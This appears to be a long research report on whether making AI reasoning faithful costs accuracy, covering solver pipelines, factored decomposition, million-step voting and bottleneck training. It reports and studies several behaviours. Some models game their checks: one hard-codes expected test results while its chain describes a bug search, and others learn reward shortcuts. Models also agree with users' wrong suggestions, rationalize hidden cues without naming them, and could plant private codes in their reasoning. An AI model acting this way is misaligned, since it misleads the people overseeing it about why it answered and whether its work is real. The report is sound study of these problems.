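Direct prediction still had the advantage when there was little computing power. According to NVIDIA, NVARC, the team that won the 2025 contest, found that long reasoning and tool use didn't fit the time limit. The team instead trained smaller models in advance to recognize patterns and adapt to each puzzle without a full program search. Li and colleagues' scaled-down program writer had run into the same limit.

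ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the grids with small video games whose rules the player must discover. A program can be useful as a working model of the game. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists an agent on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* that writes such a model in Python, checks it and uses it to plan its moves. The agent scored 99.0% on the public games for $400. ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize of 2026 to a small open model that also plays by writing and running Python.

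Large models can also do well without a fixed requirement to write code. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% on a set of private games with a setup that lets it carry forward notes it chooses, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing context. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) likewise credits GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement to keeping its earlier reasoning and compacting long histories. Scores on public and private games aren't directly comparable, and memory settings alone change scores so much that nobody can yet determine the effect of writing code from these leaderboards.

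### The cost of a format and the cost of a guarantee

Writing in a strict format, as a pipeline requires, can lower a model's accuracy whether or not a solver uses the output. Many developers require formats such as JSON, a standard way of laying out data, so that other software can read a model's output.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) argues that format restrictions make models worse at reasoning, and that stricter formats do more harm. A rebuttal from .txt, a company that develops software for structured output, attributed this result to differences between the prompts for the restricted and unrestricted conditions. *CRANE* (2025) lets the model reason freely first and constrains only the output that needs a format. A format should reduce accuracy only slightly if the model has finished reasoning before the restriction begins, but a format with no room for intermediate steps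 makes the model answer without them.

Land's experience with ARC supports the idea that formats matter. He tried nine ways of writing the grids as text and found that a poor choice lowered performance by around 10% compared with comma-separated values. Formats that are hard for a model to produce, such as lists of coordinates, did substantially worse. He also let the model reason and lay out its answer freely, because strict templates made the candidates more alike and lowered the score. His software then had to extract the grids from messier text. None of these formats makes an answer follow from stated steps, so the losses come from format alone.

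Lyu and colleagues tested Codex without the interpreter, which allows the effects of the format and the interpreter in a solver pipeline to be separated. The format effect is the change in accuracy when Codex switches from free-form reasoning to writing a program and then stating the answer itself. The interpreter effect is the further change when the interpreter, which provides the faithfulness guarantee, computes the answer instead. The table gives both in percentage points.

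| Benchmark | Effect of format | Effect of interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −41.8 | +50.8 |
| Date Understanding | −1.2 | +22.9 |
| CLUTRR | −9.0 | +19.4 |

On all three benchmarks, the guarantee caused no net loss of accuracy, since the interpreter raised accuracy by more than the format lowered it. The two effects are linked because the program format leaves the computation to the interpreter. A question like the one about Harry requires almost no computation, so an interpreter could do little to offset the accuracy lost to the format.

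Reasoning models produce a long chain of thought before they write the program, much as in CRANE, so the format probably has a smaller effect now than it did with Codex.

### Tables, documents and open-ended work

Systems that answer questions about a table often have the model write a database query and the database compute the answer. A query should do better than reading on a table with thousands of rows, where a model may skip some or add them up wrongly. It should do worse when the table's wording varies. A query that adds up sales for "United Kingdom" leaves out rows marked "UK" or "Britain" and returns a total without an error. With documents, a model first has to turn the text into rows, and the query can't use any fact the model leaves out, just as the solver couldn't use the fact that Harry is a person.

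The experiments by Lyu, Wang, Zhang, Li, Land and their colleagues don't compare a query with direct reading, so they don't measure the accuracy gap for this kind of work. HyperLogic, with its long background texts, comes closest, but its agents could reason freely about their code's output.

These experiments also don't measure the gap for open-ended writing, research or judgment, because all their questions have answers that a program or an answer key can check. In a review of earlier work, Young writes that the Faithful CoT approach does not extend to open-ended reasoning, where translation into symbols is infeasible, but he did not test this.

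A program can still handle some parts of a task that does not fit a formal language, such as adding up figures in a report or checking whether a legal deadline has passed. But to decide whether a delay was "reasonable", someone has to replace the word with conditions that a solver can check, and choosing those conditions requires most of the judgment. Measuring the accuracy of such a system would also require an agreed standard for the right answer, which open-ended questions often lack.

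## What does answering subquestions in separate contexts cost?

In a 2023 test at Anthropic, a model got 86.0% of 1,200 questions right when it reasoned freely and 81.8% when it split each question up and answered the parts in separate contexts. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the split-up method did better, with 72.6% accuracy compared with 64.7% for free-form reasoning. The figures come from *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning*, by Radhakrishnan and colleagues.

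Factored decomposition avoids the translation problem that hurts solver pipelines. Questions and answers stay in ordinary language, so the model can use unstated background facts. But the model answers each subquestion without seeing the rest of the question, so it can still lose information.

### How the steps work

One of the team's sample questions asks what surname the wife of the NBA's all-time leading scorer had before she married. Factored decomposition would handle it in three stages:

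1. Decomposition. The model reads the whole question and writes a list of subquestions. A subquestion can refer to the answer to another, so the list might be "Which NBA player has the all-time scoring record?" and "What is the maiden name of the wife of the player in answer 1?"
2. Answering. Software sends each subquestion that doesn't depend on another to a fresh context, which contains instructions, worked examples and that subquestion alone. The answer, LeBron James, goes back to the first context, where the model puts his name into the second subquestion. This repeats until the model signals that it has what it needs.
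3. Recombination. A new call receives the original question, the answer options and the list of subquestions with their answers, and picks an option.

The guarantee is weaker than a solver's because the final call, which combines the subanswers, also receives the original question, including anything in it that might bias the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also ignore subanswers that don't fit its biases, though they expect this to matter less than bias in the reasoning itself.

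They also tested an intermediate form, in which the model writes all the subquestions and subanswers in one context and then answers. It uses the same question-and-answer format as factored decomposition, but the model can see everything written so far. Comparing it with free-form reasoning shows the effect of the format, and comparing it with factored decomposition shows the effect of isolating the subquestions.

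### The accuracy gap on four question sets

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used a chat model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and drew 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets. HotpotQA questions require the model to combine facts, for example to tell whether two bands had the same number of members. The team used only the yes/no questions from this set. StrategyQA is the set where Codex's solver pipeline did badly. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. The table gives accuracy in percent and gaps from free-form reasoning in percentage points. In the direct-answer runs, the model saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning.

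| Question set | Direct answer | Free-form | One context | Gap | Separate contexts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | −0.6 | 83.0 | −4.3 |
| StrategyQA | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | +1.0 | 83.0 | −4.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | −0.7 | 85.7 | −5.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | −1.4 | 75.3 | −3.4 |
| Average | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | −0.4 | 81.8 | −4.2 |

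Accuracy fell by 4.2 points, so wrong answers rose from 14.0% to 18.2%, or by nearly a third. The standard error of the drop is 1.5 points by the formula for separate sets of questions, which puts the drop 2.8 standard errors from zero and makes it very unlikely to be chance. The true drop on questions like these is probably between 1 and 7 points. A paired calculation would probably narrow that range.

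The individual results on the four sets are much less certain, with standard errors from 2.6 to 3.4 points. Only the loss on OpenBookQA is at least two standard errors. The −0.4 gap for the one-context form is far too small to distinguish from zero.

Nearly all the loss therefore comes from isolation, which accounts for 3.8 of the 4.2 points. Some of the failures the researchers saw in the transcripts fit this. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without the rest of the question, like "When did the other band form?", and sometimes then repeated it instead of rewording it. In other cases the subanswers supported more than one option, and the recombining call had to choose without an explicit reason.

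Factored decomposition, which answers subquestions in separate contexts, raised average accuracy by 2.1 points over direct answers, a third of the 6.3-point gain from free-form chains of thought. On OpenBookQA, it was 2.3 points less accurate than direct answers. Many elementary science questions depend on a single fact, so there is little to split, and splitting them may have lowered accuracy.

On StrategyQA, answering subquestions in separate contexts scored 4.0 points below free-form reasoning and 4.0 above direct answers. A solver pipeline using Codex lost more, scoring 9.5 points below free-form reasoning and slightly below Codex's direct answers. The models differ, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the idea that accuracy falls less on questions about everyday facts when they stay in English.

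Two choices in the set-up may have helped factored decomposition. The team first picked its 14 worked examples for that method and revised them to fix failures, such as subquestions that made no sense on their own, then reused the same questions in the other prompts. The accuracy comparison also doesn't adjust for the number of model calls. Factored decomposition needs about six for the question about the basketball player's wife, compared with two for free-form reasoning.

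### What the lost accuracy bought

Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured faithfulness in three ways, adapting the tests by Lanham's and Turpin's teams:

- For truncation (cutting the reasoning short), the score adds up how far the share of unchanged answers falls below 100% at each cut, so a higher score means that the answer depended on more of the reasoning.
- For corruption (planting a mistake in one step), the score is the percentage of answers that changed.
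- For bias, they put a misleading cue in the prompt and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Measure | Free-form | One context | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy under bias | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Answering subquestions in separate contexts scored best on all three faithfulness measures, but its accuracy was 4.2 points lower than that of free-form chain-of-thought. The truncation score nearly doubled, planted mistakes changed the answer three and a half times as often, and the accuracy loss under bias fell by about two-thirds.

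The one-context form looks more faithful than free-form reasoning in the corruption test but less faithful in the bias tests. The researchers rank it higher overall by averaging the three measures, though they say they have no view on how much weight each deserves.

The tests with planted mistakes also show that factored decomposition follows its stated reasoning much less reliably than a solver does. After reading samples, the researchers judged that over two-thirds of the corrupted reasoning contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If that share holds for every method, the model with separate contexts kept its answer in about half the cases where it should have changed it. An interpreter given a program with a faulty line would always compute the faulty result.

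Part of the improvement in the corruption test may come from how the reasoning ends. The published free-form samples end with the answer, while the decomposed samples end with the last subanswer. If a model mostly follows a stated conclusion, as *The Last Word Often Wins* hypothesizes, then omitting the conclusion forces it to work from the steps. This would help explain why most of the rise in changed answers, from 9.6% to 28.7%, came with the format alone. A developer could get some of that benefit by deleting the last line of an ordinary chain of thought.

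### Accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer

The bias figures in the table average two tests that gave very different results.

In one test, the researchers rearranged the options so that the right answer to every worked example was "A", then scored the model on questions where the right answer was something else. This pattern hardly affected accuracy for any of the methods in which the model writes out its reasoning. Free-form accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.7%, and accuracy with separate contexts rose from 81.9% to 84.0%, which the researchers attributed to noise. Most of that rise came from OpenBookQA, where accuracy rose from 81.4% to 89.1%.

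In the other test, the user said they thought a particular wrong option was correct and asked what the model thought. Accuracy dropped by 21.3 points with free-form chain-of-thought, 29.1 with the one-context form and 9.2 with separate contexts. The researchers almost certainly used the same 1,200 questions as in the main results, because the scores without the cue match on all four question sets and they left no questions out.

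| Question set | Free-form, wrong suggestion | Separate contexts, wrong suggestion | Gap with suggestion | Gap without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68.3 | 77.7 | +9.4 | −4.3 |
| StrategyQA | 50.3 | 71.3 | +21.0 | −4.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 76.3 | 77.7 | +1.4 | −5.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.7 | 63.7 | 0.0 | −3.4 |
| Average | 64.7 | 72.6 | +7.9 | −4.2 |

With a wrong suggestion in the prompt, the factored form is 7.9 points more accurate, with a standard error of about 1.9. But almost all of its lead comes from the two yes/no sets, and on one of them, StrategyQA, free-form reasoning did no better than chance. With only two options, suggesting the wrong one leaves only the right one, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues warn that this probably skews the results.

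Whether this makes up for the lost accuracy depends on how often users suggest wrong answers. If a share b of questions came with a wrong suggestion and the rest had none, accuracy would be 86.0 − 21.3b for free-form reasoning and 81.8 − 9.2b with separate contexts. Separate contexts would therefore be more accurate only if more than about 35% of questions came with a wrong suggestion. The true break-even point is probably higher, because real users also make correct suggestions, which the test did not include and which would help a model that tends to agree with the user.

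A developer worried only about users' opinions could strip them from the prompt and then let the model reason freely. Answering subquestions in separate contexts also hides misleading cues that the developer didn't anticipate, as long as they don't get into the wording of the subquestions. Some cues evidently did get through in this test, either in the subquestions or in the final call, because accuracy still fell by 9.2 points.

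Isolation can also reduce bias because the model misses information. In one test, users introduced themselves and their views, then asked about philosophy, politics or research on language processing. A model that ignored the user's views would disagree with them about 50% of the time. The tested model disagreed in 4.7% of its answers with free-form reasoning and 14.7% with separate contexts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not count this as evidence of faithfulness, because the model openly discussed the user's views in its free-form reasoning. With separate contexts, it probably disagreed more often because it did not ask subquestions that would have revealed those views.

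All these figures come from one 2023 model, and the researchers could not tell how training a model to decompose questions would change the trade-off. A stronger model should write subquestions that make sense on their own, which would reduce the accuracy lost by answering them in separate contexts. Some loss might remain, because it is often unclear which details of a question matter until the model is partway through the answer.

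### Earlier systems that limited what each step could see

Two systems from DeepMind applied a similar idea to logic problems. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, tested language models on 50 logic tasks and found that they handled single steps fairly well but struggled to chain several together. Their system alternates between two model calls. The selection call reads the question and a list of statements and picks a few, and the inference call draws one new statement from them. The system adds the new statement to the list and repeats.

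With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters did over 100% better on ten logic tasks than the same kind of model used in the ordinary way. That is a relative improvement over a weak baseline, and it doesn't show how the method compares with free-form chain-of-thought.

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* restricts the first call to selecting statements that are already in the context, so the selection model cannot make up a fact. The last inference supplies the answer. The method needs a context with enough statements to answer the question, which ProofWriter provides and StrategyQA does not. The inference call still uses a language model, which could add unstated knowledge of its own.

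In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert and colleagues at the research organization Ought had a developer design the steps. The developer starts with a trivial decomposition of a science question, compares the results with reference answers, traces each failure to a subtask, splits or rewrites that subtask, and repeats the process. Most of the gains came from helping the model use a long context more effectively. This suggests that answering subquestions in separate contexts can raise accuracy when the original text is long and most of it is irrelevant to each step. The questions in the Anthropic test, by contrast, were short.

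### A million steps, one call each

A long sequence of moves can be split much more finely, because each move depends only on the current position and the previous move. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. Their system, MAKER, made every move correctly. A single free-form chain could not hold the solution, which at ten tokens a move would take more than 10 million tokens, about 160 times the limit in the Apple study of reasoning models.

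Each call to the model makes one move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the position of all the disks and a method to follow. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model replies with its move and the new position, and the software passes that position to the next call.

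The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, which got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. At that rate it would make about 1,050 errors over the whole puzzle. MAKER therefore samples several replies for each move and accepts one when it is k votes ahead of every other. If each reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies agree with each other (the worst case), the right move wins with probability

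1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

The chance of finishing the puzzle without an error is the chance of getting a single move right, raised to the power of the number of moves. The table shows the result for all 1,048,575 moves.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of no errors, if 1 reply in 1,000 is wrong | Chance of no errors, if 1 reply in 100 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0% | about 0% |
| 2 | 35% | about 0% |
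| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 99% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of k = 3 votes for each move. The first three replies nearly always agree, so each move takes only slightly more than three votes on average, and the whole puzzle took a little over three million calls. If one reply in 1,000 is wrong, raising k by one makes an error about 1,000 times less likely, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

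Voting is affordable here because each call makes a single move. If a call made m moves, two replies would count as the same vote only if all m moves matched, and the cost would grow by a factor of about 1 / pᵐ⁻¹. If p is 0.999, that factor is 2.7 for 1,000 moves per call and about 22,000 for 10,000.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but some errors in the experiment weren't. If they had been, the first two replies should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The number was much higher when the software accepted every reply it could interpret. MAKER reduces the problem by discarding replies that are longer than 750 tokens or have formatting mistakes, and asking again. Replies over about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular.

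One move still took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt lists each peg's disks from bottom to top, and the correct move was to take disk 2 from the end of one list. The two wrong replies printed in the paper both treated the first number in that list, 14, as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. If that misreading had been more common than the correct reading, voting would have selected the wrong move, and a higher k would have made that outcome more certain.

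In MAKER, a program adds each winning move to a list, and that list is the answer. No model call recombines the steps, so the last stage cannot override them as it can in the Anthropic design. The moves still come from free-form reasoning in short replies, whose text may not be faithful.

Few tasks meet the conditions this approach needs. Meyerson and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, so the model only had to follow that method, and they knew in advance what counted as a step. The correct reply to each step has to be more likely than any single wrong one, and votes have to match exactly. Exact matching is easy for "disk 2 from peg 2 to peg 1", but if the answers were sentences, another model would have to judge whether two votes agree. Meyerson and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle. A solver pipeline would need one short program instead of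 three million model calls, and would give a stronger guarantee.

In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the model also decomposed the problems itself. One call splits a problem into two simpler ones and specifies how to combine their results, other calls vote on the proposed splits and solutions, and the process repeats on the smaller problems. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini got every five-digit multiplication right and 95% of six-digit ones. A calculator would again do better, but this experiment is closer to factored decomposition of ordinary questions because the model had to find the steps itself.

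Splitting a task into tiny steps also reduces the advantage of a stronger model. On single moves, small models without reasoning training had error rates comparable to more advanced reasoning models. GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest expected cost of the proprietary models for the full puzzle, even though o3-mini, a reasoning model, made fewer mistakes. This would not apply to a question such as which of two bands formed first, because each subquestion depends on a fact. If the model has learned the wrong year, taking more votes will mostly produce the same error.

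## Can a model be trained to answer only from what it has written?

In Anthropic's version of factored decomposition, the final call still includes the original question. With a text bottleneck, the last stage receives only the written reasoning. Researchers at Stanford University trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer this way, and it scored 3.6 points lower on average than a version that had access to the question while answering.

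Other training methods encourage a model to rely on its reasoning but still let it see the question when it answers. Some improved both accuracy and faithfulness, while others improved one but reduced the other. These results depend heavily on how the researchers measured faithfulness.

### How the bottleneck works

*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that reads the question Q, writes a chain of thought C of limited length, and then answers from C alone. The paper calls such a model Markovian, after the mathematical term for a process whose next step depends only on its current state.

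A model needs training for this because its ordinary chains of thought often leave out information the second stage needs to answer. When Viteri and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to add fifteen numbers, the untrained model filled its 150 tokens with general advice about addition. After training, it kept a running total (1 + 47 = 48, 48 + 35 = 83, and so on) until it reached 761, the correct sum.

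Apart from some rescaling, the training maximizes

ln p(A | C) − ln p₀(A | C₀) − β × D(p(C | Q) ‖ p₀(C | Q))

Here A is the correct answer, p is the model in training, and p₀ is a frozen copy of the original model, which writes its own chain C₀.

- ln p(A | C) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer when it sees only its chain. It rewards chains that contain what the second stage needs. If training raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, this term rises by ln 4, or about 1.4.
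- ln p₀(A | C₀) is the same quantity for the frozen model, so subtracting it measures progress. It doesn't affect the updates in the published algorithm. Each batch contains several chains for one question, and the software subtracts the batch's average reward, which cancels any amount that all the chains share.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's writing has moved from the frozen model's. With β set to 0.1, this term penalizes text that the original model would be unlikely to write, such as a private code.

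The software makes chains with above-average rewards more likely. It also adjusts the second stage directly, so the model learns both to write its chains and to read them. Without this adjustment, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 62.0% instead of 66.6%.

### What the text can still hide

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) sets three conditions for a faithful chain. It must be sufficient (it leaves little uncertainty about the answer), complete (the question adds no information about the answer once the chain is known) and necessary (changing the chain changes the answer). The training objective rewards sufficiency, and the bottleneck guarantees completeness because the second stage receives only the chain, not the question. The answer therefore depends on the chain as a whole, but it may not depend on every step.

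A chain can meet these conditions and still mislead a reader about why the model wrote it. If the prompt includes a professor's wrong opinion about the answer, the first stage can write a plausible argument for that answer without mentioning the professor, and the second stage will then follow the argument.

The model can also choose an answer while reading the question and then write a justification for it. Viteri and colleagues think this is unlikely when a question needs more computation than the model can do while reading, and they do not claim full faithfulness. Their argument is convincing for a sum of fifteen numbers but weak for a question that only requires recalling a fact.

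Some of their results suggest that the steps don't always matter. The trained chain for the sum states the answer after its last step, so the second stage could copy it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's grid puzzles, they removed text from the start of some chains and the end of others. Removing the start lowered the bottleneck model's accuracy by 43.9 points more than it lowered the accuracy of the version that could see the question. Removing the end lowered it by only 6.9 points more. The chains probably gave the answer in their first few words, in which case the explanation that followed had little effect.

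A chain could also carry information that people don't notice. Suppose four opening phrases are equally natural and the model learns to use a different one for each of four answer options. The penalty for this code would be 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, while raising the probability of the correct answer from a quarter to nearly 1 would increase the reward by about 1.4. The comparison is rough because rewards are rescaled, but the penalty alone probably wouldn't prevent such a short code. The model is unlikely to learn one, though, when writing the answer in plain words works just as well.

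### Accuracy with and without the bottleneck

Viteri and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the same settings. One answered from the chain alone, and the other answered from the chain and the question. The table gives accuracy in percent and the gap in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Before training | Chain only | Chain and question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 | −6.2 |
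| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 | +1.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 | −13.2 |
| SVAMP (short maths problems) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 | −1.0 |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | +1.0 |
| Average | 19.2 | 66.6 | 70.2 | −3.6 |

Only the losses on GSM8K and MMLU are larger than the published margins of error, and both depend on the details of training. Without the direct adjustment of the second stage, the bottleneck model scored 62.2% on GSM8K, only 1.1 points below the version that was given the question. Another training variant reached 62.8% on MMLU, which would cut the gap to 5.9 points.

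The MMLU loss may occur because the second stage can't use some of its knowledge without seeing the question. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* that models recover facts missing from their chains by going back to the question. They checked 50 of Llama 3.1 8B's chains by hand for each of six benchmarks. A wrong chain led to the right answer in 7 of the 50 cases on ProofWriter and 17 of the 50 on PrOntoQA. With a bottleneck, the model could lose those right answers unless training also improved the chains.

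Both versions scored low, partly because their chains were limited to 100 tokens on GSM8K and 50 on SVAMP and ARC-Challenge. Even when it could see the question, the trained model scored 63.3% on GSM8K, the same as Codex with free-form reasoning in Lyu and colleagues' tests. The gap between the two versions might be quite different for a model that could reason at greater length.

The training also worked unevenly. Qwen3 4B, a smaller model from Alibaba, rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but only from 0% to 0.5% on the sums, which Llama had almost mastered. There is no matching Qwen3 version with access to the question, so these figures don't measure how much accuracy is lost by withholding it.

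### Can other models use the text?

If Llama had learned a private code, its chains would be of little help to other models. Viteri and colleagues gave its GSM8K chains to Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much older and smaller model that they considered too weak to read a sophisticated code. As training progressed, the chains made the correct answer more probable for all three models, in step with Llama's own improvement.

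This is good evidence that the chains were in ordinary language, but weaker evidence that the steps mattered, because GPT-2 could copy a stated answer. Viteri and colleagues have not yet tested the chains on human readers.

They also damaged chains by deleting or changing parts of them. Across the five benchmarks, the bottleneck model lost an average of 8.9 points more accuracy than the version that saw the question. The exception was the sums, where the bottleneck model lost 1.5 points less. Both versions relied heavily on their chains there, and each lost about half of its correct answers when 20% of the characters were changed.

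### Encouraging a model to use its reasoning

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, trained two small models as a system called FRODO. The first writes the reasoning, and the second answers from that reasoning but also sees the question. The first learns to prefer correct reasoning chains to altered or irrelevant ones. For "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?", an altered chain might discuss Neptune instead.

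Three terms shape the answering model:

- With a correct chain, the model should give the correct answer.
- With an altered chain, it should give the different answer that the altered chain supports.
- It should score the correct answer higher with the correct chain than with the altered one.

The second term discourages the model from memorizing the answer to each question, since the same question now has two answers depending on the chain of thought.

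FRODO was 1.4 to 17.0 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on written-out reasoning in all sixteen combinations of four models and four question sets. Paul and colleagues measured how much a model depended on its written reasoning by how far accuracy fell when they swapped in an altered version. With T5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Google, accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 65.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 82.1% with FRODO, and the fall after a swap grew from 32.2 to 39.9 points. On QuaRel, which asks how one quantity affects another, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 93.5% and the fall grew from 29.2 to 31.2 points. Accuracy and dependence improved together, but the dependence was far from complete, since a model that always followed the altered reasoning would lose most of its accuracy.

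Jia and colleagues change only the training updates. One of their methods blocks the answer from drawing on the prompt while the software computes an update, but the model sees the prompt as usual when it generates text. They tested their methods on models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, a model repairing code could cheat by hard-coding the expected test results while its chain described a search for the bug. They report that their methods made such shortcuts more visible in the chains and, in some settings, made models less likely to follow wrong hints. Because the model can still use the question after training, these methods encourage it to answer from its chain but don't guarantee that it will.

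### Where accuracy and faithfulness pulled apart

Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried three ways to make ordinary models more faithful: showing them examples of faithful chains, fine-tuning them on such chains, and editing their internal activity. They scored each chain from 0 to 1 with a version of Lanham and colleagues' truncation test. A higher score means the final answer becomes probable only late in the chain. The table shows five runs in which this score rose.

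| Model and method | Questions | Accuracy | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on its most faithful chains | LogiQA | 47% → 43% | 0.40 → 0.51 |
| GPT-4, prompted with its most faithful correct chains | TruthfulQA | 90% → 82% | 0.04 → 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on its most faithful chains | TruthfulQA | 56% → 55% | 0.23 → 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted with its most faithful chains | LogiQA | 47% → 54% | 0.40 → 0.47 |
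| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on the most faithful of ten chains per question | AQuA | 43% → 50% | 0.61 → 0.67 |

Accuracy fell in three runs and rose in two. Each accuracy figure has an error of 3 to 5 points, so most of these changes could be chance. On TruthfulQA, Llama lost almost no accuracy after fine-tuning on faithful chains. Ley and colleagues also report a drop of about 20 points, but this is relative to fine-tuning on correct answers alone, which raised accuracy to 75%. Editing the models' internal activity did not significantly improve either measure.

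Before any of these changes, GPT-4 had an accuracy of 90% on TruthfulQA and GPT-3.5 had 64%, but GPT-4's faithfulness score was 0.04, compared with 0.30 for GPT-3.5. Part of this trade-off comes from how faithfulness is measured, because a model that can answer correctly without its chain scores close to zero even if everything in the chain is true.

Tests with altered chains have a similar problem. Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 often recognized altered steps in GSM8K problems as wrong and then reasoned correctly. Swapping the chain lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 21 points and ChatGPT's by 56, although GPT-4 was the more accurate model. Training a model to follow its written steps strictly would remove this ability to recover from mistakes.

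### Training reasoning models for faithfulness

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two reasoning models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The model being trained writes a chain of thought, which is cut off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three other models, the listeners, see the question and each shortened chain, and continue from there to an answer. The reward grows with the number of listener answers that match the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The listeners are about as capable as the trained model, whereas some researchers train models to write for weaker checkers.

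They then measured accuracy on four sets of reasoning questions and ran a hint test like Young's, counting how often the chain cited a hint that had changed the answer. The table gives the average change from the original model in percentage points.

| What the training rewarded | Qwen3: accuracy | Qwen3: hint credited | Phi-4: accuracy | Phi-4: hint credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener agreement | −3.2 | +4.1 | −2.2 | +3.7 |
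| Correct answers | +2.8 | −2.3 | +3.1 | −1.4 |
| Both in one reward | −1.5 | −2.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Crediting the hint | −4.9 | +12.6 | −4.2 | +9.0 |
| Listener agreement, then separate training on correct answers | +1.8 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +2.5 |

Combining both goals in a single reward left both models worse on both measures. The last method avoided this conflict by first training for agreement and then training a small add-on to the model only on the words of the final answer. Its gains are modest, and two of the four test sets have only 120 and 202 questions, so a 2-point change there is two to four questions. The clearest accuracy gain was on 3,259 logic grid puzzles, where Qwen3 rose from 32.6% to 35.7% and Phi-4 from 27.4% to 30.6%.

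Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report larger accuracy improvements in *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, but they use a different meaning of "faithful". Their training rewards observable faithfulness, where the steps are valid, supported by evidence and consistent with the answer. They distinguish this from causal faithfulness, where the chain reflects the computation behind the answer.

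In *FaithRL* (2026), which also measures support, the share of steps backed by evidence rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, and accuracy on GSM8K ended 14.6% above that of standard reinforcement learning. In *GRACE* (2026), rewarding a 1.7-billion-parameter model only for its task score lowered the share of steps that a judge model found faithful to the supplied text from 67.7% to 63.6%. Adding a reward for faithful steps reversed that decline and raised the model's scores on the two tasks from 53.5 to 56.0 and from 39.1 to 40.1. Well-supported steps are useful and seem compatible with accuracy, but a model can write them after settling on its answer.

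Faithfulness can be hard to reward even when it is observable. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, giving credit only when the answer was correct and a consistent chain supported it. The models learned shortcuts to the reward instead of how to tell valid reasoning from invalid. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that no current approach reliably improves faithfulness under more comprehensive measures.

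### From small models to frontier ones

The conflict that Sivakumaran and colleagues found is the result most likely to apply to larger systems, because frontier developers also rely on reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The conflict could be much larger or smaller in those systems, since its size depends on the mix of rewards and on how often a model already acknowledges a hint.

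The bottleneck's 3.6-point accuracy loss is harder to generalize to models that reason at length. Viteri and colleagues allowed at most 150 tokens per chain on the question sets, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 26,572 reasoning tokens per problem in Amonkar and colleagues' tests. A chain that long could restate the whole question. The second stage would then probably lose little accuracy, but it could also answer from the restated question and ignore the reasoning steps. A strict length limit would prevent this, but it would also prevent the long reasoning that makes these models accurate.

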